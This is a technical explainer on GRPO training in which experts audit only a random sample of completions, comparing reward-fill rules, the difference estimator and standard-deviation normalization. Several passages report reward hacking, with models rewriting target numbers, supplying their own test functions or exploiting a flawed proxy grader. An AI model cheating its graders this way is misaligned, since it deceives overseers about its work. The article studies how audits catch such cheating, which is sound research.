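# Group-relative advantages and loss averaging when only a few completions are audited

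## The training step, random audits and what "unbiased" means

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a grader scores each one. The training step then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at school and competition mathematics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with it a year later, and the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as particularly popular for reasoning tasks.

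GRPO suits mathematics and code because a program can score every answer at almost no cost. For other work, such as research plans and short stories, an expert has to judge quality, and a training run produces far more text than experts can read. One possible solution is to have experts score a random sample of the answers, scale up those scores to represent the rest, and run GRPO as before. Whether this works depends on how GRPO calculates weight updates from the scores.

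### The policy gradient and its baseline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A completion, $y$, is one sampled answer to a prompt, $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a model with weights $\theta$. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, $J$. The weights affect $J$ only by changing how often each completion comes up, because they have no direct effect on the grader. The gradient of $J$ is therefore a sum, over all possible completions, of the reward times the gradient of the probability. This sum has far too many terms to compute.

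Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard escape. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the impossible sum turns into an average over completions drawn from the model itself, which a computer can estimate by drawing some:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

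The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ more likely. The first factor, the advantage, is a signed number that sets how far they move. A positive advantage makes the completion more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Most language model training has this form. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary pretraining as the case where the first factor is 1 for every token, and training on filtered correct answers as the case where it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To see the effect of missing scores, we therefore only need to follow the advantage, which is one number per completion.

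The simplest advantage is the reward itself, which gives a gradient that is correct on average but noisy. If all rewards lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled completion, with a weaker push for the poor ones. Because probabilities must sum to one, the good completions eventually gain probability at the expense of the poor ones, but this takes many samples.

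Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of this noise and leaves the average alone. The reason is short. Averaged over the model's own samples, the direction factor is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Any number that does not depend on the sampled completion therefore multiplies a term that averages to zero. A sensible number to subtract is the model's usual reward on this prompt, so that the advantage measures how much better or worse than usual this completion did.

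Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the model usually gets on a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* identifies two problems with the critic. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed. The grader also usually scores only the finished answer, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO drops the critic and samples a group of $K$ completions for the same prompt, using the group's mean reward as the baseline. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question.

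The group mean includes the completion's own reward with weight $1/K$, so it depends on the completion. This makes the expected update $(K-1)/K$ of the true gradient, or seven eighths in a group of eight. The expected update still has the right direction, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates for its smaller size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls reward minus group mean the unbiased advantage, which is correct up to that constant factor.

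### The GRPO objective

The original objective also contains a penalty that holds the model near a reference copy of itself. It involves no rewards, and Liu and colleagues leave it out. Without it, GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big( \rho_{i,t}\, A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \Big), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

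and the loss is the same expression with its sign reversed. Here $r_i$ is the reward of completion $i$, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability under the weights that produced the sample. The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability far on the strength of one batch, and it has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every $\rho$ equals 1.

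At that first update the gradient for one group reduces to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i \, \frac{1}{|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the policy gradient again, with three operations between the rewards and the weights.

Centering subtracts the group's mean, which leaves the centered advantage, $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$. Dividing this by the group's standard deviation gives the normalized advantage, so that a group whose rewards barely differ carries as much weight as one whose rewards differ a lot. The last step averages over tokens, here with the factor $1/|y_i|$, so each token in a longer completion gets a smaller share of that completion's advantage. There are other ways to do this averaging, and the one chosen is called the aggregation rule. Liu and colleagues point out that the PPO objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by length. GRPO added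 both divisions, and both have been disputed since.

### Why the expert sees so little

Buck Shlegeris argued in a 2024 essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that limited human time is a more central problem for AI oversight than the one people often picture, in which the system does something too subtle for a human to judge. Humans could judge any one action if they spent long enough on it, but there are many actions and little time for each. The discussion under the essay gives the example of a software agent that edits a code base, runs tests and submits its change. To rate the change and rule out a planted vulnerability, a reviewer has to understand the relevant code, the new tests and the purpose of the change. A reviewer could do that once, but not for every sample in a training run. Shlegeris adds that speed matters too, because online training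 works worse when labels arrive late. GRPO is online training, so the model has to write new completions at each step, and their scores have to come back before the next step.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 and 18 points, respectively, but required up to the order of 100,000 scored samples. At ten minutes per story, a human would need more than eight working years to score that many. Ye and Benton treat this run as a ceiling for comparing other methods and call it impractical for real training.

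The obvious substitute is a proxy reward, a fallible score that is easy to obtain for every completion. In the same experiments, training on a weaker model's grades recovered at best 8% of the possible gain for the stories and 39% for the plans. These figures come from the best checkpoint, before the models learned to get higher grades from the weaker model by writing completions that the expert graded lower.

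Watching the proxy more closely does not help much. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for automatic checkers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts a hundred answers, and compare a world where all of them are right with one where thirty are wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so the model receives the same rewards and makes the same updates, and the complete training log has the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the log therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. That takes outside information, which Moya and colleagues get from audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct.

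More generally, an audit is a costly, trusted check of one completion that returns a score. A trusted score can still be noisy. When Ye and Benton had their stand-in expert grade the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

### One audit in a group of eight

If completions are picked for audit at random, with known probabilities, we can correct for the selection mathematically. If the expert instead picks whichever ones look interesting, nobody can say how the checked completions relate to the rest. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule for sample surveys, which is to divide each observation by its probability of entering the sample. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, counts a household with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an interview as a thousand households. Moya and colleagues use it for their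 audits, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what it does inside GRPO.

In a full audit, an expert reads and scores every completion in the group. If the scores for a group of eight are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their mean is 0.5, so the first completion has a centered advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and the last has 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

Now the expert has time to check only one of the eight completions. The audit draw, the random choice of which completion to check, gives each a 1/8 chance. Inverse-probability weighting divides the checked completion's score by 1/8, which multiplies it by 8, and the seven unchecked completions get a reward of zero. If the draw picks the first completion, its score of 0.9 becomes a reward of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The group's mean reward is then 7.2 / 8 = 0.9, and the centered advantages are +6.3 for the first completion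 and −0.9 for each of the others.

Those numbers look nothing like +0.4, and the second-best completion in the group gets the same −0.9 as the worst. But this was one draw out of eight. When the draw falls on the second completion instead, the first gets −0.8; when it falls on the third, −0.7; and so on down to −0.1. The eight possible advantages of the first completion add up to 6.3 − 3.1 = 3.2, and 3.2 / 8 = 0.4, exactly what the full audit would have given it. The same sum works for every completion in the group:

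| Expert score | Advantage when the draw picks it | Sum of its advantages over the other seven draws | Average over all eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +6.3 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | +5.6 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.7 | +4.9 | −3.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | +4.2 | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | +2.8 | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | +2.1 | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | +1.4 | −3.8 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | +0.7 | −3.9 | −0.4 |

### Why the average comes out right

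Nothing here depends on the particular scores, or on there being exactly one audit. Let $s_i$ be the score the expert would give completion $i$, let $p_i$ be its chance of an audit, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the draw picks it and 0 if not. The reward that enters training is $\hat r_i = m_i s_i / p_i$. Since $m_i$ averages to $p_i$, the reward averages to $s_i$. The centered advantage is this reward minus the mean of all such rewards in the group, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

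$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \hat r_j\Big] = s_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

The right-hand side is the full-audit advantage. The update multiplies each advantage by that completion's gradient. The completions are generated before the audit draw, so their gradients are fixed and the equality also holds for the whole update. "Unbiased over the audit draw" means that the update, averaged over all possible audit draws, equals the one a full audit would give.

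Unbiasedness requires only that every completion has some chance of being audited and that these chances are set before the draw. If a completion has no chance of an audit, no weight can make up for the missing expert score. The audit decisions need not be independent. In the example they aren't, because auditing one completion rules out auditing the other seven. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that auditing whole groups and auditing scattered completions give the same expected update, and differ only in noise, if each completion has the same chance of an audit either way and a caught cheat gets the same corrected reward.

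Their own setting starts with a score from a quick check, so the weighting applies to the correction to that score instead of the score itself. In one task, an arithmetic puzzle, a model can cheat by rewriting the target number in its own solution file. The quick check gives 1.2 to anything that passes, and a full audit would give a cheat −0.8. With an audit probability of 0.28, a caught cheat receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28, or about −5.94, while an uncaught one still receives 1.2. The average of the two, weighted 0.28 to 0.72, is −0.8.

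"Unbiased" can refer to either of two random steps. The model samples the completions, and then a random draw picks which of them to audit. The argument above covers only the draw, with the completions held fixed. It shows that the audited update, averaged over the draw, equals the full-audit update. Averaging over the completions as well gives the gradient of the expected expert score, up to a factor of $(K-1)/K$, by the earlier argument about baselines.

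An unbiased estimate is also correct only on average. The first completion averages +0.4, but any single draw gives it either +6.3 or a value between −0.8 and −0.1. The standard deviation across draws is about 2.2, more than five times the +0.4 being estimated. Whenever the expert reads the worst completion in the group, the update raises its probability. The argument for tolerating this is that training takes many steps over many prompts, with a fresh draw for each group, so the errors may cancel while the signal accumulates.

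Experimental evidence suggests that checking a small share of responses can be enough. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that the language model could exploit. Training on that reward alone reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. With true verification of 5% of the responses, accuracy reached 0.98, the same as with verification of all of them. Wang used a learned model to predict the outcome of each response, rather than entering zeros for the unverified 95%, and used the verified responses to correct the predictions so that the result stayed unbiased. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how few checks may suffice, but weaker evidence for the bare scheme in the table.

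The proof relies throughout on swapping the order of averaging over draws and computing the update. This is valid when every step from the rewards to the update is linear in the rewards, meaning that it only adds them up or multiplies them by numbers that the rewards do not influence. Centering is linear, and so is applying length weights, which depend on how long the completions are and not on how they scored. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is not linear, because the draw changes the divisor along with the rewards. Li and colleagues also identify two later steps that are nonlinear in the gradient: optimizers that adapt their step size to past gradients, and the common practice of shrinking any gradient that exceeds a set length. With either of these, centered advantages still give the full-audit gradient on average, but the average change in the model's weights can differ from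 the one a full audit would produce.

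## What reward to give a completion nobody checked

A centered advantage subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, so every completion needs a reward, including those the expert never read. A trainer can set the unread completions' rewards to zero and scale up the audited score, leave those completions out of the calculation, or start from a proxy reward and use the audits either to replace it or to correct it. These four rules produce very different updates from the same single audit.

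### Leaving unaudited completions out

The simplest rule uses only the scores that exist. Each audited completion gets its score minus the mean of the audited scores, and every other completion gets an advantage of zero:

$$A_i = m_i\Big(s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j s_j\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of audits in the group; as before, $s_i$ is the expert's score and $m_i$ marks the audited completions. With one audit, the mean of the audited scores is the audited score itself. If the expert reads the best completion in the group of eight, its advantage is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and if the expert reads the worst, it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the model learns nothing in either case. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the standard deviation of one number is zero, or 0/0 under the formula that divides by $n-1$.

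The rule starts to work with two audits. If the two audited completions score 0.9 and 0.1, they get +0.4 and −0.4, and the other six get zero. Averaged over all 28 possible pairs, the best completion gets about +0.057, one seventh of its full-audit advantage of +0.4. More generally, when $n$ of $K$ completions are audited at random, each completion gets on average $(n-1)/(K-1)$ of its full-audit advantage. This factor is the same for the whole group, so multiplying the advantages by its inverse makes the rule unbiased, except at $n=1$, where every advantage is zero. Under this rule, an expert with time to read one completion in eight should read two in every other group rather than one in every group.

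### Zero, or a better flat guess

Zero fill with inverse-probability weighting is unbiased and needs no proxy, but it is noisy. If a completion has audit probability $p_i$ and would score $s_i$ when audited, the variance of its reward over the audit draw is $(1/p_i - 1)\,s_i^2$, which is $7s_i^2$ when $p_i = 1/8$.

Because that formula uses the score itself, the noise depends on where the expert's scale has its zero. Suppose the expert added 100 to all eight scores, so they ran from 100.1 to 100.9. The full-audit advantages would not change, but auditing only the best completion would give it an advantage of about +706 instead of +6.3.

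The trainer can reduce the variance by starting every completion at a guess $g$ and scaling up only the difference between the audited score and the guess, so that the reward is $g + m_i(s_i - g)/p_i$. With a guess of 0.5, an audit of the best completion gives it a reward of 0.5 + 8 × 0.4 = 3.7. The group mean is then 0.9, and the advantages are +2.8 for that completion and −0.4 for each of the others. Over all draws, the best completion's average advantage is still +0.4, but the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 0.9. The trainer could use the average score from earlier audits as the guess.

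Zero is a good guess when auditing for something rare. Moya and colleagues audit answers that an automatic checker has accepted, each with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the run. A wrong audited answer counts as one divided by that probability, and everything else counts as zero. The result estimates how often the checker accepts wrong answers, without labels for unaudited or rejected answers.

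### Overwriting a proxy reward

Often a cheap grader can score everything. Suppose that such a grader comes within 0.1 of the expert on seven of the eight completions, but the eighth fools it: the expert would give that one 0.1, and the grader gives it 1.0. Overwriting uses the grader's score, $q_i$, for every completion except the audited one, which gets the expert's score:

$$\hat r_i = m_i s_i + (1 - m_i)\, q_i$$

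Averaged over the audit draw, this reward is $p_i s_i + (1-p_i) q_i$, so when one completion in eight is audited, the proxy still has seven times the weight of the expert score. The table shows the resulting centered advantages.

| Expert score | Proxy reward | Advantage from the proxy alone | Average advantage with overwriting | Full-audit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
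| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

The worst completion still has the highest average advantage in the group. Its advantage is −0.39 when the expert audits it, but about +0.4 in the other seven draws. Its average would turn negative only if the expert audited more than half of all completions.

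Overwriting also mixes two graders' scores in one comparison. If the proxy scores every completion 0.2 too high, it still ranks them perfectly, but the audited completion falls 0.2 behind the others just because the expert read it. This error averages out over many draws if every completion is equally likely to be audited, but if the expert reads some kinds of completion more often than others, training pushes the model away from those kinds whatever their quality.

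When an audit catches a cheat, the reward that overwrites the original could be set lower than the completion deserves, to make up for the cheats that audits miss. Li and colleagues tried this on LeetCode programming problems, where a model could cheat by supplying its own test function. They audited a third of the passing answers, picked individually at random, and gave a caught cheat −2.5, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. In the last ten of 40 training steps, cheats made up 46 to 56% of the answers, compared with 53% in a run without audits. Those runs also divided by the group's standard deviation, so overwriting may not be the only reason for the failure.

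### Correcting the proxy instead

The fourth rule keeps the proxy reward and adds the weighted difference between the two scores:

$$\hat r_i = q_i + \frac{m_i}{p_i}\,(s_i - q_i)$$

Averaged over the draw, this is $q_i + (s_i - q_i) = s_i$, so the proxy cancels, however bad it is. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers call it "doubly robust". The second name comes from problems where nobody knows the audit probabilities exactly, and the estimate is right if either the probabilities or the proxy is right. In an audit scheme the trainer sets the probabilities, so the proxy doesn't have to be right.

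What the proxy does affect is the noise. Wang proves that the variance over the draw is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\Big)(s_i - q_i)^2$$

so a completion that the proxy scores correctly has no noise in its reward. Zero fill is the special case in which the proxy is always zero.

In the group of eight, the best completion has a proxy reward of 0.8 and would score 0.9 in an audit. If it is the one audited, its reward becomes 0.8 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6 and its advantage is +0.9. The worst completion has a proxy reward of 1.0 but would score only 0.1 in an audit. If it is the one audited, its reward becomes 1.0 − 8 × 0.9 = −6.2 and its advantage is −5.9. If one of the other seven is audited instead, the worst completion's advantage is between +0.3 and +0.5. Its average advantage over the eight possible draws is −0.4, the same as if all eight completions were audited.

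| Rule | Audited reward | Unaudited reward | Average advantage, best completion | Average advantage, worst completion | Variance, summed over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited completions only | not needed | not needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero fill, weighted | $s/p$ | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 17.6 |
| Flat guess of 0.5, weighted | $0.5 + (s-0.5)/p$ | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| Overwriting | $s$ | $q$ | +0.23 | +0.30 | 0.08 |
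| Difference estimator | $q + (s-q)/p$ | $q$ | +0.4 | −0.4 | 5.1 |

With one audit per group and advantages that are centered but not divided, the weighted rules are unbiased and the other two are not.

The last column shows that the flat guess is, surprisingly, less noisy than the proxy. Variance grows with the square of the proxy's error, so a single error of 0.9 adds more variance than eight moderate ones. If the grader had given the worst completion 0.1 instead of 1.0, the total would be about 0.2. When a proxy is usually good but sometimes badly wrong, pulling its scores toward the average may therefore work better than using them unchanged.

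The proof requires the proxy score to be fixed before the audit. If the trainer refits the grader on the new expert scores before computing the correction, the grader will match the expert's scores on the audited completions, so the correction shrinks toward zero while the errors on the unaudited ones remain. Wang avoids this by fitting the predictor on earlier data only. The verifier can make mistakes as long as its error rate is known. For a yes-or-no verifier that gives the wrong verdict with probability $\eta$, Wang replaces a verdict $Y$ of 1 or 0 with $(Y-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. At an error rate of 10%, a "yes" counts as 1.125 and a "no" as −0.125, so the expected score equals the true value.

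When Moya and colleagues subtract their estimate from the checker's reward, the result is the same rule. The correction that Li and colleagues apply in their arithmetic puzzle is also the same rule, with the quick check as the proxy. In that puzzle, an audit doesn't change the reward of an honest answer, so auditing adds noise only to the rewards of cheating answers. With an audit probability of 0.28, a cheating answer's reward has a standard deviation of about 3.2, in groups where ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1.2.

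The difference estimator's noise seems to make the model learn less. In all three of their runs with this estimator and centered advantages, cheating fell below 1% by the end of training, but the model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer of the held-out problems than with a biased alternative. The alternative overwrote caught cheats and audited whole groups, starting with those where few answers passed, so the fill rule was not the only difference. But a full audit came within about two points of the alternative, and the difference estimator's update equals the full audit's on average, so noise is the more likely cause of the gap.

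### The arithmetic experiment

Wang's fine-tuning experiment directly compares three of the four rules. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, solved arithmetic expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt also mentioned a classmate's answer, which was right 30% of the time. A program that checked the final number served as the expert. Half of the proxy reward came from a predictor of correctness, fitted to 4,096 checked responses from the model before fine-tuning. The other half was a bonus for giving the classmate's answer, a deliberate flaw that the model could learn to exploit.

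Each run trained on 25,600 responses, in groups of eight. Wang used RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group. With eight responses, the resulting advantage is exactly 8/7 of the centered advantage, and the training settings list no division by the standard deviation. The results therefore apply to GRPO with centered advantages but provide little evidence about the version that divides by the standard deviation.

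When each response had a 5% chance of being checked, about two thirds of the groups had no checked response and 28% had exactly one. Only 6% had at least two, the minimum for the audited-only rule. The table gives means over three runs.

| Reward | Responses checked in training | Final accuracy | Accuracy averaged over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0 | 0.318 | 0.406 |
| Overwriting, 5% checked | 1,242 | 0.320 | 0.423 |
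| Zero fill, weighted, 5% checked | 1,288 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| Difference estimator, 5% checked | 1,263 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Difference estimator, recalibrated proxy, 5% checked | 1,288 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
| Every response checked | 25,600 | 0.982 | 0.967 |

With the proxy alone, the model ended up giving the classmate's answer 99.7% of the time. Its peak accuracy of 0.82 owed little to training, because in two of the three runs the untrained model was the best checkpoint. Making the penalty for moving away from the original model ten times as strong slowed the decline, and final accuracy was 0.80. Overwriting barely helped at 5%, and at 20% it reached an accuracy of only 0.45.

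Zero fill, which uses no proxy, reached a final accuracy of 0.975. The weighted rules' final accuracies are too close to rank with three runs each, but the rules differ in how fast they learn. Every run with the recalibrated proxy had a higher average accuracy over training than every run with zero fill, as the variance formula predicts.

Recalibration replaces the raw proxy with the success rate of earlier checked responses that had similar proxy scores and the same number of operations. It helps because the copying bonus makes the raw proxy a poor predictor. The proxy gives at most 0.5 to a correct answer that differs from the classmate's, so the correction has to be large even when the model is right. The recalibrated runs also used more checks where the expected error was large. That change alone gave an average of 0.942, so both changes seem to help a little.

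The recalibrated runs used 5,384 checks, including the 4,096 used to build the proxy, and averaged 0.949. Zero fill with 20% of responses checked used 5,060 checks and averaged 0.936. The gain is small for the work of building a proxy, although one that already exists, such as a general-purpose model used as a grader, would require no expert time.

The task also suited sparse checks, because the untrained model was already right about four times in five and each answer was either right or wrong. Training on an expert's graded, slightly noisy scores for long research plans would probably take more audits to make the same progress.

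### Labeling whole prompts

Another family of methods labels prompts instead of individual completions. In math, one reference answer is enough to score every completion in a group, so a trainer can collect reference answers for only some of the prompts. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a completion a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer if there is one, and otherwise for matching the most common answer in its group, known as a pseudo-label. All the rewards in a group come from the same rule, so no completion is rewarded differently merely because someone checked it, and the problem of one audit per group doesn't arise.

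The majority can be wrong. Suppose five of eight completions agree on a wrong answer, two have the right one and one has another wrong answer. The pseudo-label gives the five an advantage of +0.375 and the two correct completions −0.625. Scoring against the true answer would instead give them −0.25 and +0.75, respectively. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, so its majority is larger the next time.

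Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether such errors cause training without labels to fail. They trained models on true labels, on pseudo-labels, and on pseudo-labels with the wrong ones removed. With all the pseudo-labels, performance improved at first and then fell sharply. Removing the wrong ones kept it stable, which is good evidence that the errors caused the decline, rather than the lack of labels. But removing them requires the true answers, so their practical method trains classifiers to guess which pseudo-labels are right. It keeps those, gets true answers for the prompts where an error would distort the advantages most, and drops the others. With true answers for 20% of prompts, it came much closer to the performance of fully labeled training than pseudo-labels alone did.

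TRAPO starts with a set of labeled prompts and uses them to choose which unlabeled prompts to train on. During training, it tracks how often each prompt's completions match the answer, or the pseudo-label if the prompt is unlabeled. It then trains on the unlabeled prompts whose curves have a similar shape to the average curve of the labeled ones. With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled prompts, a 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 42.6% on six math benchmarks, while the best method without labels reached 38.3% with 45,000 prompts. Without this selection, adding 3,000 unlabeled prompts and using the model's own confidence as the reward improved on training with the 1,000 labeled prompts alone by only 0.6 points.

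The curve test is strict, because progress on a single prompt is often uneven even when its pseudo-label is right. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that TRAPO used only about 12.3% of the unlabeled prompts with reliable pseudo-labels. GeoMin instead compares the model's internal activations on unlabeled completions with those on labeled completions known to be right or wrong. With 10% of the labels, it beat the strongest competing method by 4.1 points and beat training on all the labels.

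These results are impressive, but they depend on cheap group-wide scoring. A short story has no reference answer, so scoring a group of eight in full takes eight expert readings, and eight different stories have no majority answer either. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, replace the majority vote with a language model that acts as a judge. A small labeled set shows how far the judge's scores tend to be from the true ones, and each unlabeled completion gets a range of plausible rewards in place of a single number. The advantage compares the midpoints $c$ of these ranges pair by pair and gives less weight to pairs with wide ranges:

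$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

$h$ is half the width of a range, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly width counts. If every range has zero width, this is the ordinary centered advantage. Otherwise the widths can change the advantage's sign, for instance when a completion scores below only one other completion, whose score is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues report an average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks 5.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method that mixes labeled and unlabeled prompts.

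The ranges come from completions that the model wrote before training. Lee and colleagues adjust them as the model's writing changes, assuming that a given pattern of judgments still corresponds to the same true quality. If the model learns to fool the judge, that assumption fails, and without new expert scores during training the ranges would not widen.

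## Dividing by the group's standard deviation when one completion is audited

The weighted rules are unbiased with centered advantages, but the original GRPO also divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation. When the expert reads one completion per group, this division removes the size of the expert's score and keeps only whether it was above or below the fill value.

### One reward against seven equal ones

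Suppose the trainer gives every unaudited completion the same fill value, $f$, and gives the audited one a reward of $f + d$. The difference $d$ includes everything the audit contributed, including the inverse-probability factor. If $f = 0$ and the audit probability is 1/8, $d$ is eight times the expert's score.

The group's mean is $f + d/K$, so the audited reward lies $d(K-1)/K$ from the mean and each of the others lies $-d/K$ from it. The squares of these distances add up to

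$$\frac{(K-1)^2 d^2}{K^2} + (K-1)\,\frac{d^2}{K^2} = \frac{(K-1)\,d^2}{K}$$

The sample variance is this sum divided by $K-1$, which is $d^2/K$, and the standard deviation is $|d|/\sqrt{K}$. Dividing the centered advantages by it gives

$$A_{\text{audited}} = \mathrm{sign}(d)\,\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\,\mathrm{sign}(d)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

In a group of eight these are 2.475 and 0.354, whatever the size of $d$.

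For the group with scores from 0.9 down to 0.1 and zero fill, auditing the best completion gives centered advantages of +6.3 and −0.9, as before, and a standard deviation of 2.55. Auditing the worst gives +0.7 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.28. In both cases, dividing by the standard deviation gives +2.475 for the audited completion and −0.354 for each of the others. Leaving out the factor of 8 would not change these results, because it multiplies both the centered advantages and the standard deviation.

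Implementation details change the two numbers only slightly. Some code divides the sum of squares by $K$ instead of $K-1$, which makes them 2.646 and 0.378. Most code also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Li and colleagues used 0.0001 in one task and 0.000001 in the other, and even the larger constant would change the advantages here by less than 0.1%. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a group of two always compares one reward with one other, so the division leaves only the sign of their difference.

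The same cancellation has made real training runs fail, with a small bonus in place of the audit. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. A success earned 10 points and a failure 0, with a small bonus for correctly predicting what the model would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, little besides the bonus varied, so the division made its advantages as large as those from a real difference in success. Wang tried three coefficients for the bonus, from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across coefficients, and task success ended at 1% or less in each. (Values above 2.475 were possible because the code computed the standard deviation over as many as 200 single steps.) Removing only the division returned success to the level of training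 without the bonus.

### The average over all draws

Let $z_i$ be +1 if the expert's score for completion $i$ is above the fill value, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they are equal. When the draw picks completion $i$, its advantage is $z_i(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$. When the draw picks another completion $j$, it is $-z_j/\sqrt{K}$. If all $K$ draws are equally likely, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{(K-1)\,z_i}{\sqrt{K}} - \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{z_j}{\sqrt{K}}\Big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

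where $\bar z$ is the mean of the signs in the group.

With zero fill, all eight scores in the running example are above the fill value, so every sign is +1 and each completion's advantage averages zero across draws. The best completion gets +2.475 in the one draw that audits it and −0.354 in the other seven, and so does the worst, so the expert's reading provides no signal. The reading does add noise, because each update still makes the audited completion more likely and the other seven less likely. Each completion's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.94 across draws.

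A fill value in the middle of the scores restores a signal. With a guess of 0.5, the four better completions each average +0.354 and the four worse ones −0.354, so the ranking within each half is lost. A full audit with division would preserve that ranking, giving the best completion +1.37 and the fourth-best +0.34. When only one completion is audited, division reduces the expert's grades to pass or fail, with the fill value as the pass mark. With centering alone, the guess affects only the noise, but with division it determines what the model learns. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 moves the fourth-best completion, which scores 0.6, from +0.35 to −0.27.

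If we also average over the completions the model might have written, the expected update is a positive multiple of the gradient of

$$\Pr(s > f) - \Pr(s < f)$$

where $s$ is the expert's score. The model learns to beat the fill value often, and it doesn't matter by how much. Suppose it can write a cautious story that always scores 0.55, or an ambitious one that scores 1.0 four times in ten and 0.45 otherwise. The ambitious story is better on average, at 0.67. With a fill value of 0.5, however, the cautious story always passes and the ambitious one usually fails, so training with the division favors caution.

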